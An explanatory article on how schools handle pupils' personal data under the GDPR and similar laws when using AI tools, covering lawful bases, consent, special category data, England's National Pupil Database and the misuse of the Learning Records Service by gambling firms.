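# Data protection in school AI systems: how schools handle pupils' personal data under GDPR-style rules

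## School records, AI tools and the law that governs them

Schools keep records on every pupil, and data protection law limits what they may collect, who may see it and how long they may keep it. In the European Union that law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which has applied since May 2018. It covers personal data, which is any information about an identified or identifiable person, and it applies to primary schools as it does to banks. Schools now also process parts of these records with artificial intelligence (AI) tools. Some are specialised tools that read enrolment forms, recognise faces, mark essays or estimate which pupils will drop out. Others are general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which teachers use for their own paperwork. Few of the GDPR's rules are specific to AI, but its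 general rules apply whenever these tools process personal data.

### One pupil's records

Lena, an invented pupil, is eleven and moves to a state secondary school in September. Her parents fill in an enrolment form with her name, date of birth, address, home language and previous school, and their own phone numbers. They tick a box for a nut allergy and give her religion so that the school can place her in the right religious education class. The school office enters all of this into the student information system (the central software for enrolment, attendance, marks and contact details) and adds a photograph.

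Most of this is ordinary personal data, but Lena's allergy and religion are special category data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. *What data protection means for schools*, guidance from the Department for Education, which is responsible for schools in England, lists the special categories as racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic and biometric information, health, and sexual matters or orientation. Home language is not on the list, though it can suggest ethnic origin. Lena's photograph is ordinary data if it only helps teachers identify her. If a system uses it to compute a biometric template, a string of numbers that lets the system recognise her later, the template is special category data.

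English schools also take a register twice a day, which makes about 380 entries over a 190-day school year. Each entry marks Lena as present, late or absent, and an absence gets a code for the reason. The code I stands for illness and R for religious observance, so a single letter can be special category data. Over a year, these codes can reveal a chronic condition, or a family's religion even if the family left the religion box empty.

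A pupil's teachers record her marks, comments and test results, and the online learning platform logs when she opened an exercise and how long she took. Her schoolwork is also personal data. An essay on "a difficult week" may describe her mother's cancer, in which case the teacher or AI tool that marks it handles health data about someone other than the pupil.

A support file for a pupil with suspected dyslexia might hold a psychologist's report, a plan for extra time in tests and a counsellor's note about her parents' separation. Not all of this is special category data in law, but the Department for Education advises schools to treat several other kinds of record as if they were: safeguarding matters, special educational needs and disability (SEND), contact with social services, and the pupil premium, which is extra funding for disadvantaged pupils.

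Deleting a pupil's name from a spreadsheet does not necessarily take the data outside data protection law. Vincent-Lancrin and González-Sancho, writing for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in 2023, distinguish direct identifiers, such as a name or pupil number, from indirect ones, such as postcode, birth date or enrolment in a special programme. Together, indirect identifiers can single out a pupil, and the risk is highest for pupils with rare characteristics. If a pupil called Lena is the only girl in her year with extra time in tests, a table of results by sex and support status reveals her marks. They also point out that personal data can come from inference. A prediction that Lena will leave school early is personal data about her, even though nobody in her family supplied it.

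### Where AI comes in, and why schools want it

Schools can use AI at each of these points. At enrolment, software can read scanned forms and help to allocate school places. At registration, a camera system can compare pupils' faces with stored templates. Marking tools can score essays and draft comments, and predictive systems can use absences and marks to estimate which pupils will struggle or drop out. The EU AI Act, a separate law, classes several of these uses as high-risk. A teacher can also paste notes about a pupil into a chatbot without the school buying the tool or deciding to use it.

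Some automated use of pupil data predates chatbots. *Children's Data Protection in Education Systems* (Persson, 2019), a report for a Council of Europe committee, described how Bristol City Council experimented with using nightly extracts of school pupil data to predict which children might need social care. Essex County Council was predicting which children would not be "school ready" by their fifth birthday. Other software drew up classroom seating plans from records of pupils' behaviour. In 2023, Vincent-Lancrin and González-Sancho still described automated systems as very rare in education.

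Teachers' own use has grown quickly since then, though the figures depend on what teachers were asked. In its 2024 international teacher survey, the OECD asked lower secondary teachers about their use over the previous twelve months. Yanatma's *How are teachers in Europe using AI in the classroom* summarised the results for Euronews. England's Department for Education asked in December 2025 whether teachers had ever used generative AI in their role, and published the answers in *School and college voice*. The National Education Union's *State of education* covers day-to-day use by the union's members in English state schools in February 2026. Kenney's *AI use ‘cuts teacher workload but not hours worked’, study suggests* reported on a June 2026 YouGov poll of 1,033 UK teachers, commissioned by the education technology show Bett.

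| Source, place and date | Teachers using AI | Using it for marking |
|---|---|---|
| Yanatma, EU average, 2024 | 32% | 26% of users |
| *School and college voice*, England, December 2025 | 82% primary, 78% secondary | 8% of primary users, 34% of secondary users |
| National Education Union, England, February 2026 | 76% | 7% of all teachers |
| Kenney, UK, June 2026 | 80% | 8% of users |

The 34% for secondary schools in England looks out of line, probably because that answer also covered assessments, plagiarism checks and feedback. The European average covers a wide range, from 14% in France to 52% in Albania, which is outside the EU. Accounts of the June 2026 poll differ on weekly use, with Kenney giving four in ten teachers and Bett Brasil 52%. The two agree if the higher figure is a share of AI users only, since 52% of the 80% who use AI is about 42% of all teachers. In the United States,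 *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026), a report for the polling firm Gallup, found that 59% of school educators had used AI tools the year before. Growth there may have stopped for now, as *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reports that educators' use held steady over the past year.

For data protection, what teachers use AI for matters more than how many use it. Lesson resources are the most common use in the English and UK surveys, and a worksheet on volcanoes, for example, needs no pupil data. But in the YouGov poll, 39% of the teachers who used AI had used it for pupil reports and 13% for SEND papers, or roughly three in ten and one in ten of all teachers. Teachers can draft a report without typing in the pupil's name, but the figures don't show how many leave it out.

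Schools have good reasons to want these tools, and the most obvious is less paperwork. Of the AI users in the YouGov poll, 51% said AI eased their workload, and regular users tended to save an hour or two a week. In the Gallup survey, 64% of users said AI had freed time for the parts of the job that matter most to them. But only 35% of the UK users worked fewer hours as a result, and 9% said their workload had grown.

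The argument for prediction is that it lets schools help pupils earlier. A tutor with thirty pupils may not notice that Lena's Friday absences began in the month her maths marks fell, while software that scans every record each night probably would. In *Mining for Knowledge, Not Trouble*, Ismayilzada, Karimov and Saarela describe the hoped-for benefits as better teaching, more personal learning and more students who succeed. Faster feedback matters too, since a pupil who gets comments the same evening can revise an essay while she still remembers writing it. However, the survey evidence consists of teachers' estimates of their own time, which show little about whether pupils learn more or drop out less.

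### The principles of Article 5

Article 5 of the GDPR lists the principles, usually counted as seven, that every use of personal data must satisfy, whether or not it involves AI.

The first principle is lawfulness, fairness and transparency. Lawfulness means that the school needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6, which for a state school's core work is normally its public task. Fairness rules out a marking tool that gives pupils lower scores for writing in their second language. Transparency means that Lena's parents can find out, in words they understand, that software reads her essays.

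Under the principle of purpose limitation, a school must collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not later use them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. For example, it may not pass the phone numbers that parents gave for emergencies to a tutoring company for advertising. Feeding old attendance registers into a dropout model is a harder case. The test in *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* is whether the new use is compatible with the original purpose. Ismayilzada and colleagues overstate this rule when they write as if every new analysis needed fresh consent. Research and statistics count as compatible if the required safeguards are in place, but using a model to flag named pupils for intervention is neither research nor statistics, so the school has to justify that use on its merits.

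Data minimisation limits the school to data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose. For example, the canteen needs to know a pupil's allergies and account balance, but not her marks. The principle is harder to apply to predictive tools than to most others because more data often makes a model more accurate, so a school could argue for collecting almost anything that might help.

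The accuracy principle requires the school to take every reasonable step to correct or erase wrong data without delay. Suppose Lena arrives late and signs in at the office, but is still marked absent on the register. If the register is connected to other systems, that error can trigger a message to her parents, raise her absence rate and change her predicted risk, so the school has to correct the copies as well.

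Under the storage limitation principle, the school may keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. It may need to keep exam results for decades, but not last year's lunch payments. The integrity and confidentiality principle requires the school to secure data against accidental loss as well as intrusion. Ismayilzada and colleagues describe a group of technical colleges where instructors can see students' performance but not their contact details, and office staff can see enrolment records but not marks. By the same logic, Lena's maths teacher should be able to see that she gets extra time, but not read the counsellor's note.

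Under the last principle, accountability, the controller is responsible for complying with all the others and must be able to show that it does. A school that uses a marking tool should have a written record of why it chose the tool, which data go in and who checks the results. Many schools seem poorly prepared to produce one. In the National Education Union's survey, 49% of teachers said their school had no AI policy for staff or students, and 48% in the YouGov poll reported no written policy. Some of those schools may have a policy that their teachers have never seen, but that would be little better. Persson argued in 2019 that purpose limitation, minimisation and transparency often fail in practice without strong enforcement.

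### Who is responsible, and why children get more protection

The controller is the body that decides why and how to use personal data. The Department for Education's *Privacy information* names schools, or the trusts that run them, as controllers for most of the data they collect. In some countries the controller is the municipality. When a school must send a copy of some records to the ministry, the ministry becomes an independent controller of that copy, with its own duties. Two bodies that make these decisions together are joint controllers. Merton Council's *Explaining the language around data protection*, a London borough's glossary, notes that a school is sometimes a joint controller with the local authority or the ministry.

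A processor handles personal data only on the controller's behalf and as the controller instructs. Merton gives the school's catering supplier as an example. In Lena's case, the company that hosts the student information system is a processor, and so is the maker of the marking tool, as long as it does only what the school has instructed. If the maker decides to use her essays to improve its own product, it becomes a controller for that use because it has chosen the purpose itself. The school remains responsible when it hires a processor. This matters because, as Persson observed, most of those who handle a child's data are outside the school, in hundreds of companies that process it in the cloud.

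Children get extra protection because they may be less aware of the risks, the consequences and their own rights, according to Recital 38, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Recital 38 Special protection of children’s personal data*. (A recital is part of the law's preamble and guides how courts read the articles, but creates no duty by itself.) The recital specifically mentions marketing, the creation of personality or user profiles, and services offered directly to a child. Profiles are the most relevant to schools, since a dropout score is effectively a profile. The case for protection is stronger in schools because attendance is compulsory, so Lena cannot take her data elsewhere if she dislikes the software. Persson also warned that predictions made in childhood could affect a person for life.

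### Laws on the same model

Several other laws rest on the same principles. The UK kept *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) as domestic law after leaving the EU, under the name UK GDPR, and has since made small changes to the wording of Article 5. Parliament made further changes in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Department for Education's manual *Data protection in schools* (2023), last updated in November 2026, includes a checklist for the Act. Brazil adopted its Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados (LGPD) in 2018, and India its Digital Personal Data Protection Act (DPDP Act) in 2023. South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA) dates from 2013 and predates the GDPR. Convention 108+, the 2018 update of a Council of Europe treaty on data protection, binds states, which must write its rules into their own law.

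The laws use different terms (India's controller is a "data fiduciary", South Africa's a "responsible party"), and many of their safeguards differ. They all define personal data broadly, make a body responsible for how the data are used, require legal grounds for that use, limit it by purpose, require security, give people the right to see and correct their data, and provide for a regulator. Much of this predates all of these laws. The OECD's privacy guidelines, which Vincent-Lancrin and González-Sancho set out in full, already had principles on purpose, data quality, security and accountability in 1980.

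The GDPR may soon change. On 21 October 2026 the EU's member states agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), aims to simplify the rules on data, privacy and cyber reporting. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes. They still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament. The definition matters to schools because a narrower one could put pupil records without names outside the law once a supplier holds them.

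## The legal ground for using pupil data, and the limits of consent

A school must choose one of the six lawful bases in Article 6 of the GDPR for each purpose before it collects pupils' data. If none fits, the school may not use the data, however helpful the tool. Consent is the most familiar basis but the wrong one for most of what a school does.

### The six lawful bases

The legal grounds a school can rely on for using pupil data depend partly on whether national law treats the school as a public authority, as it does most state schools.

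| Lawful basis | State school | Private school |
|---|---|---|
| Legal obligation | Where a law requires the record | Where the same law applies to it |
| Public task | The usual basis for teaching and assessment | Only where a law gives it the task |
| Consent | For extras that a pupil can refuse at no cost | The same |
| Contract | Mainly for staff | For staff and fee-paying parents |
| Vital interests | In emergencies | In emergencies |
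| Legitimate interest | Only outside its official tasks | Yes, after weighing the pupil's interests |

Every legal basis except consent requires the use of the data to be necessary. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Data Protection Toolkit for Schools* (2024), a guide from Ireland's regulator, a school should ask whether it could reach the same goal in a less intrusive way or with less data. If it could, it may have no valid basis. The Department for Education's *Sharing personal data* gives an example from England. A police officer looking into a pupil's welfare asks for records of her attendance, wellbeing and behaviour, and for her full educational record. The school shares everything except the full educational record, which the officer does not need.

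The legal obligation ground covers records that a law requires a school to keep. In Ireland, sections 20 and 21 of the Education (Welfare) Act 2000 require principals to keep a register of pupils and a record of their attendance. The Data Protection Commission expects schools to cite those sections to families, not just the Act. It also warns that, under this duty, a school may share only what the law specifically requires.

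The public task basis covers teaching and most related activities. *Sharing personal data* gives the example of a school that relies on it to share pupils' names and classes with the maker of a maths tool. The school updates its privacy notice and informs the parents, but does not ask their permission. The same guidance advises against relying on consent for safeguarding, because a parent's refusal could leave a child in danger.

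Contract is of limited use as a legal ground, because the person whose data the school uses must be a party to the contract. The Data Protection Commission's *Fair Processing of Personal Data* (2025) gives the example of a school's contract with its teachers. A private school's contract is usually with the parents, so it is a stronger ground for using their payment details than their child's marks. Having pupils accept a supplier's terms does not solve the problem either. A draft of the Council of Europe's guidelines on children's data in education said that nobody should expect children to enter into contracts with third parties.

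A school that relies on legitimate interest has to name the interest, show that it needs the data for that purpose, and weigh the interest against the pupil's interests and rights. The Data Protection Commission gives the example of a school that wants to print old photographs in a centenary book. The school could hardly trace decades of former pupils to ask for consent, but it might have a legitimate interest in publishing. A school that counts as a public authority can use this basis only for matters outside its core functions, such as security cameras in the car park. Irish law generally does not count recognised schools as public authorities, but it does count those run by an education and training board, so two publicly funded schools in the same town can have different options.

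The UK has added a further legal basis, "recognised legitimate interests". Wrigleys' *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026), a law firm's note for schools, suggests that it may apply when schools share information with the police and safeguarding authorities.

### Why public task must rest on a law

Under Article 6(3) of the GDPR, a school that relies on legal obligation or public task to use pupil data needs a basis in EU or national law. For a legal obligation, that law must determine the purpose. For a public task, the school's use of the data must be necessary for a task that the law lays down. This requirement matters because a school that relies on public task does not ask the family for consent. Almost everything a state school does is in the public interest in some sense, so without the requirement a public body could authorise itself to do whatever it thought beneficial.

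The law does not have to mention the software. Under Recital 45, one law can be the basis for several uses of data, so a statutory duty to assess pupils could cover both a paper mark book and a marking tool, provided the tool is necessary for the assessment.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) examined a very general provision on employees' data in C-34/21, a case about livestreamed lessons. In 2020 the education minister of Hesse, a German state, allowed pupils who could not be in the classroom to join lessons by live video if they, or the parents of minors, consented. Nobody asked for the teachers' consent, and their staff committee went to court. The minister relied on the provision, part of Hesse's data protection law, which let employers process employees' data where necessary for the employment relationship. Hesse's legislature had intended it as one of the "more specific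 rules" for employees' data that Article 88 of the GDPR allows countries to write.

The CJEU's *Hauptpersonalrat der Lehrerinnen und Lehrer beim Hessischen Kultusministerium* (2023) confirmed that the GDPR applies to lessons in state schools, even though member states run their own education systems. It also held that a "more specific rule" must differ in content from the GDPR's general rules and include concrete safeguards for the people concerned. Hesse's provision appeared only to repeat a necessity test from Article 6. National courts must disregard such a provision unless it can still serve as the law that Article 6(3) requires. The CJEU left the final assessment to the German court, as its press release, *Live streaming by videoconference of classes in state school education* (2023), states.

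The ruling concerned teachers' data, and its demand for specific safeguards comes from Article 88, which covers only employment, so that demand does not extend to pupils' data. The CJEU's reading of public task does carry over. The school must be performing a task in the public interest, and its use of the data must also rest on a law that satisfies Article 6(3). A clause that allows schools to process whatever data their tasks require probably adds little to the GDPR, and the school still has to point to the provision that gives it the task.

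Norway applies the GDPR without being in the EU. The Norwegian Government's *The Expert Group’s recommendations and proposals* describes considerable uncertainty there about the lawful basis for learning analytics, software that analyses data on pupils' activity to steer teaching. Some schools and municipalities used the tools rather uncritically, while others held back. The expert group regarded learning analytics as high-risk by definition, so it proposed a separate provision in the Education Act. The provision would describe the technique ("machine analysis and alignment") and the tasks it may serve, such as adapting teaching to the pupil and giving feedback during the course. It would also require schools to assess the pedagogical and ethical aspects first.

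The group acknowledged that its wording would only clarify the tasks already in the Act and would not create a new lawful basis. It also cautioned that schools might take the provision as an invitation to use more analytics, and that wording tied to one technology would soon be out of date.

### The second test, for special category data

Schools need more than a lawful basis under Article 6 to use data on health, religion or biometric identity. Article 9 prohibits the use of this special category data unless one of ten conditions also applies, according to SWGfL, a British online safety charity. The three that matter most in schools are explicit consent, the vital interests of someone who cannot consent, and a substantial public interest laid down in law.

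Suppose a pupil goes into anaphylactic shock on a school trip and her teacher tells the paramedics about her peanut allergy. The Data Protection Commission considers that vital interests would probably satisfy both Article 6 and Article 9 of the GDPR, because her life is at risk and she cannot consent. Routine records need a different pair of legal grounds. England's Department for Education, for example, relies on public task for its own use of some children's data and on substantial public interest for the special category data among them. UK law attaches further requirements to several of Article 9's ten conditions, including substantial public interest.

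### Why consent tends to fail in schools

Valid consent is free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and schools have the most trouble with the first requirement. Under Recital 43 of the GDPR, consent is unlikely to be free where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly if the controller is a public authority. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's regulators, explains in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) that people usually have no realistic alternative to accepting a public authority's terms. In a school the imbalance is also personal, because the people who ask pupils for consent also mark their work and can put them in detention.

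*Consent in Schools*, published by the campaign group Privacy International on 2 December 2026, considers what options a family has if it objects to a school's technology. Keeping the child at home is rarely possible, because some schooling is compulsory in most countries and parents can face prosecution. Changing schools seldom helps either. There may be only one other school nearby, and it often charges fees, is religious, or belongs to the same authority and uses similar technology. Home schooling depends on the parents' skills, money and free time.

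This argument is strong for systems that no pupil at a school can avoid, such as cameras at the entrance. It is much weaker for a tool that a pupil can skip while staying in the same class, because refusing it doesn't mean changing schools.

Parents can also withdraw their consent at any time. The school must then stop the processing and delete the data, unless it has another purpose, with its own lawful basis, for keeping them. The European Data Protection Board does not let a controller switch to a different basis once there is a problem with the consent, and considers it fundamentally unfair to tell people they have a choice when they do not. A school therefore misleads parents if it asks for consent to something it would do anyway.

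North Ayrshire Council in Scotland had difficulty with both its legal basis and the quality of the consent when it introduced facial recognition for school lunch payments. The council first claimed public task as its basis and then switched to consent, according to *ICO takes action on facial recognition in schools*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Privacy International's *ICO warns North Ayrshire Council for adopting facial recognition in schools* reports that the council also claimed 97% of parents had agreed. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, thought consent was the appropriate basis but found that the council had not met the requirements for it. The 97% figure is weak evidence that the consent was valid, since parents who think they have no choice will also sign. In the Skellefteå case, which also involved facial recognition, Sweden's regulator rejected consent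 because of the imbalance of power, according to the Digital Freedom Fund's *Protecting Children's Digital Rights in Schools*.

### When consent can work

Schools can still rely on consent in some cases. The European Data Protection Board accepts it for a public school that wants to print pupils' photographs in a student magazine, as long as those who refuse lose no education or services. The ICO's *Case study* on the North Ayrshire schools applies the same principle to facial recognition for lunch payments. A pupil who declines it must be able to pay by swipe card, PIN or cash, and must not wait longer or pay more.

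A German university has relied on consent for an AI tool. *Autonomous LLM-generated Feedback for Student Exercises in Introductory Software Engineering Courses* (Metzger, 2026) describes a program at the University of Duisburg-Essen that sends students' answers to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and returns points and comments. Both the exercises and the tool were voluntary. Metzger told students in advance where their answers would go, and they consented by uploading them. The program removed names and student numbers before sending the answers, and deleted the answers when the session ended. Of 843 active students, 314 used the tool at least once.

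The students seem to have felt free to refuse the tool, since 63% of them did not use it. Few seem to have refused because of privacy, which accounted for about 4% of the 73 survey responses from non-users, while a preference for feedback from people accounted for 18%. Students also had an alternative, because they could get human feedback at exercise meetings.

It is less clear whether the alternative was equal. Students who got good scores from the tool at the first attempt did better in the final exam, even after Metzger allowed for prior knowledge and effort, whereas attendance at the meetings made little difference. Students chose whether to use the tool, so it may not have caused the better results. If it did, those who declined were at a disadvantage, and the better such a tool works, the harder it is to call consent to it free. An eleven-year-old whose teacher knows who has signed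 up is also less free to refuse than these students, who were adults on a large university course.

The GDPR sets no general age at which pupils can consent for themselves. The Data Protection Commission leaves schools to judge whether a pupil understands what they are agreeing to, and suggests involving both parent and child where that makes sense. The two may disagree, as when a parent is happy for the local newspaper to print a 15-year-old's talent show photograph but the 15-year-old is not.

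### What the age of digital consent covers

Article 8 of the GDPR sets 16 as the age from which children can give their own consent, though countries may lower it to no less than 13. The European Data Protection Board explains that this rule applies only when a company or other provider offers an online service directly to a child and relies on consent to process the child's data. A common mistake is to think that it lets pupils above the age limit agree to anything their school does with their data, and that the school must always ask a parent if they are younger.

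Article 8 applies when an online service is offered to a child and relies on consent. If a 12-year-old opens an account with a gaming platform that relies on consent, the platform needs a parent's authorisation. It must make reasonable efforts to check ages and to confirm that the adult has parental responsibility. Once the child reaches the age set by national law, the parent's consent remains valid, but the platform has to tell the child that she can now withdraw it herself. Article 8 does not cover an attendance register, which is not a service offered to the child and does not rely on consent. It also does not cover a maths platform that a school uses as part of its public task, whatever the pupils' ages, because that use does not rely on consent.

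### Choosing a basis for four tools

Suppose Lena's school is buying an electronic register, a fingerprint reader for the canteen, an AI marking tool and a tutoring chatbot for pupils who want extra practice.

The attendance register is the easiest use of pupil data to justify. Attendance law requires the school to keep one, so the basis is legal obligation, whether the register is on paper or in software. The school should cite the exact provision in its privacy notice. It also needs an Article 9 condition for codes that reveal illness or religion, most likely substantial public interest. Parents cannot opt out of the register. However, the obligation covers only the entries that the law requires, so if the software also calculates a risk score from them, the school has to justify that separately.

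The school cannot rely on legal obligation for the canteen fingerprint reader, because no law requires fingerprints for lunch. Public task is also doubtful, because the ICO considers facial recognition unlikely to be necessary for serving school meals, and the same reasoning applies to fingerprints when a card would work. That leaves consent under Article 6 and explicit consent under Article 9, with cash or a card available on equal terms. In England and Wales, the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 adds stricter rules. According to *Sharing personal data*, the school needs written consent from at least one parent and cannot use the fingerprints if any parent objects. It also cannot use them if the pupil refuses, even if both parents have agreed. These rules do not depend on the age of digital consent.

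Public task is the best candidate for the marking tool's lawful basis, because assessing pupils is central to a school's legal duties. Consent would work badly because if some families refused, the teacher would have to mark their children's essays by hand, perhaps days later or by a slightly different standard, and those marks would still count. Public task is weakest on necessity, since teachers have always marked without the tool. The school should be able to explain what it gains from the tool, and should leave out any data the tool doesn't need, starting with names. Article 9 also applies to essays about illness or faith, and the simplest solution may be to keep them out of the tool. If the supplier wants to train its own models on the essays, it needs a lawful basis for that purpose, which the school's public task does not provide. A private school with no statutory task would have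 to rely on legitimate interest and record how it weighed the pupils' interests.

The chatbot is the only one of the four for which consent could work much as it did at Duisburg-Essen. Lena is eleven, so her parents would have to give it. Article 8 also requires parental consent if the company offers the service directly to pupils on the basis of consent, because no EU country may set the age at which children can consent for themselves below 13. The school would need to offer comparable help to pupils who decline, such as a homework club with a teacher, and no mark should depend on using the chatbot. If Lena's maths teacher later wants to set compulsory homework in it, the old consent forms will not cover that. The school would have to establish public task as the legal ground for the new use and tell families before the first assignment.

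## Registration: how pupil records are created, linked and reused

The enrolment form that Lena's parents filled in starts a record that other bodies will copy for decades. The school enters the answers in its own system, which feeds a national database, and the government passes extracts from that database to researchers, councils and others. A wrong answer, or the answer to an unnecessary question, can end up in all of these places. England is a good example because its national database of named pupils is more than twenty years old and the government now plans to link school records with those of other services.

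### From the admission form to the school's system

A school needs less information to decide whether to offer a child a place than to teach them. At the application stage, the school or local authority may need the child's date of birth and address, and perhaps the name of a sibling already at the school. It needs to know the child's religion only if the school gives priority to members of a faith. The school doesn't need health information, such as a nut allergy, until the child has a place. If it asks for everything on one form, it also collects health data about applicants who never enrol.

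Some excess questions come from the government. Persson (2016), in *School census changes add concerns to the richest education database*, objected to a plan to collect pupils' country of birth without public or parliamentary consultation. The Department for Education dropped the question two years later. Blank answers cause a different problem. According to Privacy International's *From Playground to Database*, an October 2025 account of English pupil data, some schools heard they could "ascribe", or guess, a pupil's ethnicity if the parents had not given one. Unless the school labels the guess, everyone who later receives the record will take it for the family's own answer.

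Schools can use AI to read scanned paper forms and enter the details in a database. This saves typing, but plausible errors are the most serious because they are easy to miss. If the software reads a pupil's date of birth as 4 March instead of 3 April, the system will probably accept it because it is a valid date. Staff who approve forty forms in a row might miss the error unless they compare each entry with the scan.

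Software also helps to allocate places. In England this mostly means applying published criteria, such as distance from the school, to families' ranked preferences. This need not involve AI, and parents can check the result against the criteria, which they could not easily do with a model that predicted which applicants would do well. The EU AI Act classes AI systems that decide admissions as high-risk. Even a simple program needs correct data, because a child may lose a place if the recorded address is out of date.

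Once Lena has a place, the school keeps her record in its student information system. The record includes a unique pupil number, which she keeps when she changes schools. Privacy International describes these systems as increasingly commercial and cloud-based. They combine data about pupils, families and staff, including health and safeguarding records. Schools may add information from the local authority, the police or children's social care, so Lena's record can contain statements that her parents never made and have never seen. Some suppliers are now adding AI search and chatbots to these systems, which makes it easier for staff to find forgotten notes, including incorrect ones.

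### The National Pupil Database

Schools and local authorities must send the Department for Education regular data returns, such as the school census. The department links these with exam results to build the National Pupil Database (NPD), which mostly covers children who attended school in England from 2001–02 onwards. The department's privacy notice, *National Pupil Database (NPD)* (2022), lists the types of data held, including names, addresses, ethnicity, special educational needs, absences, exclusions, contact with children's services and what pupils did after leaving school. The department relies on public task as its lawful basis for this database, not on parents' consent.

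The department uses the data to publish school performance tables and to study which policies work. It also shares extracts with schools, local authorities, researchers, organisations that promote children's education or wellbeing, and organisations that fight crime. A panel with some external members considers each request.

When the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audited the Department for Education in early 2020, it found that the department's data-sharing panel had limited oversight of external sharing. It also found that the department relied too heavily on "public task" as its legal basis for sharing. The department's *Data Protection ICO Audit Closure Summary* (2023) describes the changes since then. The department now requires a data protection impact assessment, a written assessment of the risks, for every share with a third party. It publishes a list of shares each quarter,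 and most new research projects must use the data through a secure service at the Office for National Statistics instead of receiving their own copies.

The Department for Education also wants larger and more timely data flows from school systems, and proposes testing them in a procurement notice, *Pilot to assess DfE-MIS data exchange for sector insight and policy decisions*. According to Schools Week's *DfE wants to scrape real-time MIS data from schools*, ministers believe this could let heads compare their schools with others and speed up government decisions. Sir Jon Coles, who leads England's largest academy trust, strongly opposes the department's plan for a national "data spine". He called it an "extraordinary overreach" of government powers in Tes' *Sir Jon Coles* (2026) and "an expansion of the surveillance state" in Dyson's *DfE pondered launching in-house MIS to save schools cash*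 (2026). Tes reports that education unions and sector groups also urged the government not to rush.

### How learning records came to serve gambling firms

The Learning Records Service (LRS) is a separate Department for Education database that holds the qualifications of people aged 14 and over. A college can use it to check an applicant's grades or eligibility for funding. The ICO's *Department for Education warned after gambling companies benefit from learning records database* (2022) gives the fullest account of its misuse. At the time, 12,600 organisations had access to names, dates of birth, gender and achievements, and in some cases email addresses and nationality.

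One of them had been a training provider called Edududes Ltd. A company called Trustopia told the department that it was Edududes' new trading name, and the department gave it access. Trustopia was an employment screening firm that had never provided any government-funded training. It used the database to sell age checks to companies including GB Group, which helped gambling firms confirm that their customers were over 18. Presumably, a learner's record that matched the name and date of birth a customer had entered counted as evidence of the customer's age.

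The misuse went on from September 2018 to January 2020. The department did not notice because nobody regularly checked what users of the database were doing. It learned of the misuse from a newspaper and then reported the breach to the ICO. Schools Week's *DfE reprimanded after pupil data used by gambling firms* identifies the newspaper as the Sunday Times.

The ICO announced "prolonged misuse" of the data of up to 28 million children, but Trustopia's searches concerned 22,000 learners. The larger figure is the number of people whose data the weak controls exposed. In its letter to the department, the ICO (2022) wrote more cautiously that the database held 28 million records, some of them about children.

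The ICO found that the department had breached two data protection principles. It breached the principle of lawfulness, fairness and transparency because learners did not know about the age checks and could not object to them. It breached the principle of integrity and confidentiality because it had failed to prevent unauthorised use. The ICO considered a fine of £10,030,000 but issued a reprimand instead on 2 November 2022. The Information Commissioner, John Edwards, had said in June that year that the ICO would try to reduce the effect of public sector fines on the public. He called the department's processes "woeful", but reasoned that a fine would have had little impact because the money goes back to the government. The ICO could not act against Trustopia because the company had dissolved before the investigation ended.

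Hasan, in *ICO reprimand for misuse of children's data*, asks whether this was a proportionate response or a let-off. Edwards's point about the money is sound for a central government department. But a reprimand puts pressure on a department mainly through publicity, which the newspaper had already supplied. The department had also made the most important repairs before the reprimand. It had applied stricter registration checks since February 2020, when the ICO's compulsory audit began, withdrawn access from 2,600 organisations and started looking for excessive searches. The reprimand added five required measures, including clearer information for learners and a thorough DPIA.

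### Who may reuse a record, and for how long

Trustopia's age checks clearly breached purpose limitation, because they used data collected for qualifications to check people opening betting accounts. For harder cases, Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists what a controller must consider before it reuses data for a new purpose. The list covers the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which the controller collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption. Sending Lena's record to her next school is clearly compatible with the purpose for which it was collected.

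Legislation can also permit reuse for a purpose that would fail this test, if the reuse is necessary and proportionate for an aim such as preventing crime. This is how a database built from school returns can lawfully supply data to crime-fighting bodies. Parents who want to know where a record may go therefore have to check other laws and the department's published list of data shares, as well as the purpose on the form.

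The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping school records. The Department for Education suggests that schools write a retention schedule, which sets a period for each type of data. In England, schools and the state keep records for very different lengths of time.

| Record | Usual period | Reason for the period |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in admission and attendance registers | Six years | Attendance regulations |
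| Main pupil file at the last school | Until the pupil is about 25 | Common practice, partly in case of legal claims |
| Extract from the NPD | Set for each project | The terms of the share |
| The NPD itself | Until age 70 | Long-term research |
| The LRS | 66 years, as of the 2022 case | The department's own policy |

Privacy International writes that the government has kept the national records indefinitely since 2002. That seems to be out of date, because the Department for Education revised its policy after the audit and now keeps the data until three years after the state retirement age. The difference is small for Lena, whose absences at eleven will stay on file for almost sixty years. The department wants to link schooling with later earnings, which takes decades of data, and the GDPR allows longer storage for research and statistics. But the department's own notice describes this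 exception as covering data processed "purely" for those purposes, and also lists crime-fighting organisations among the recipients. The research argument would be stronger if the department used the older records only for research.

A school cannot use research as a reason to keep every file forever. It must also apply its retention schedule to copies, including exported spreadsheets and data held by its suppliers. A small school may well find this difficult, since the Department for Education reported in 2023 that it was still reviewing how long it kept its own back-ups.

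### A single identifier for every child

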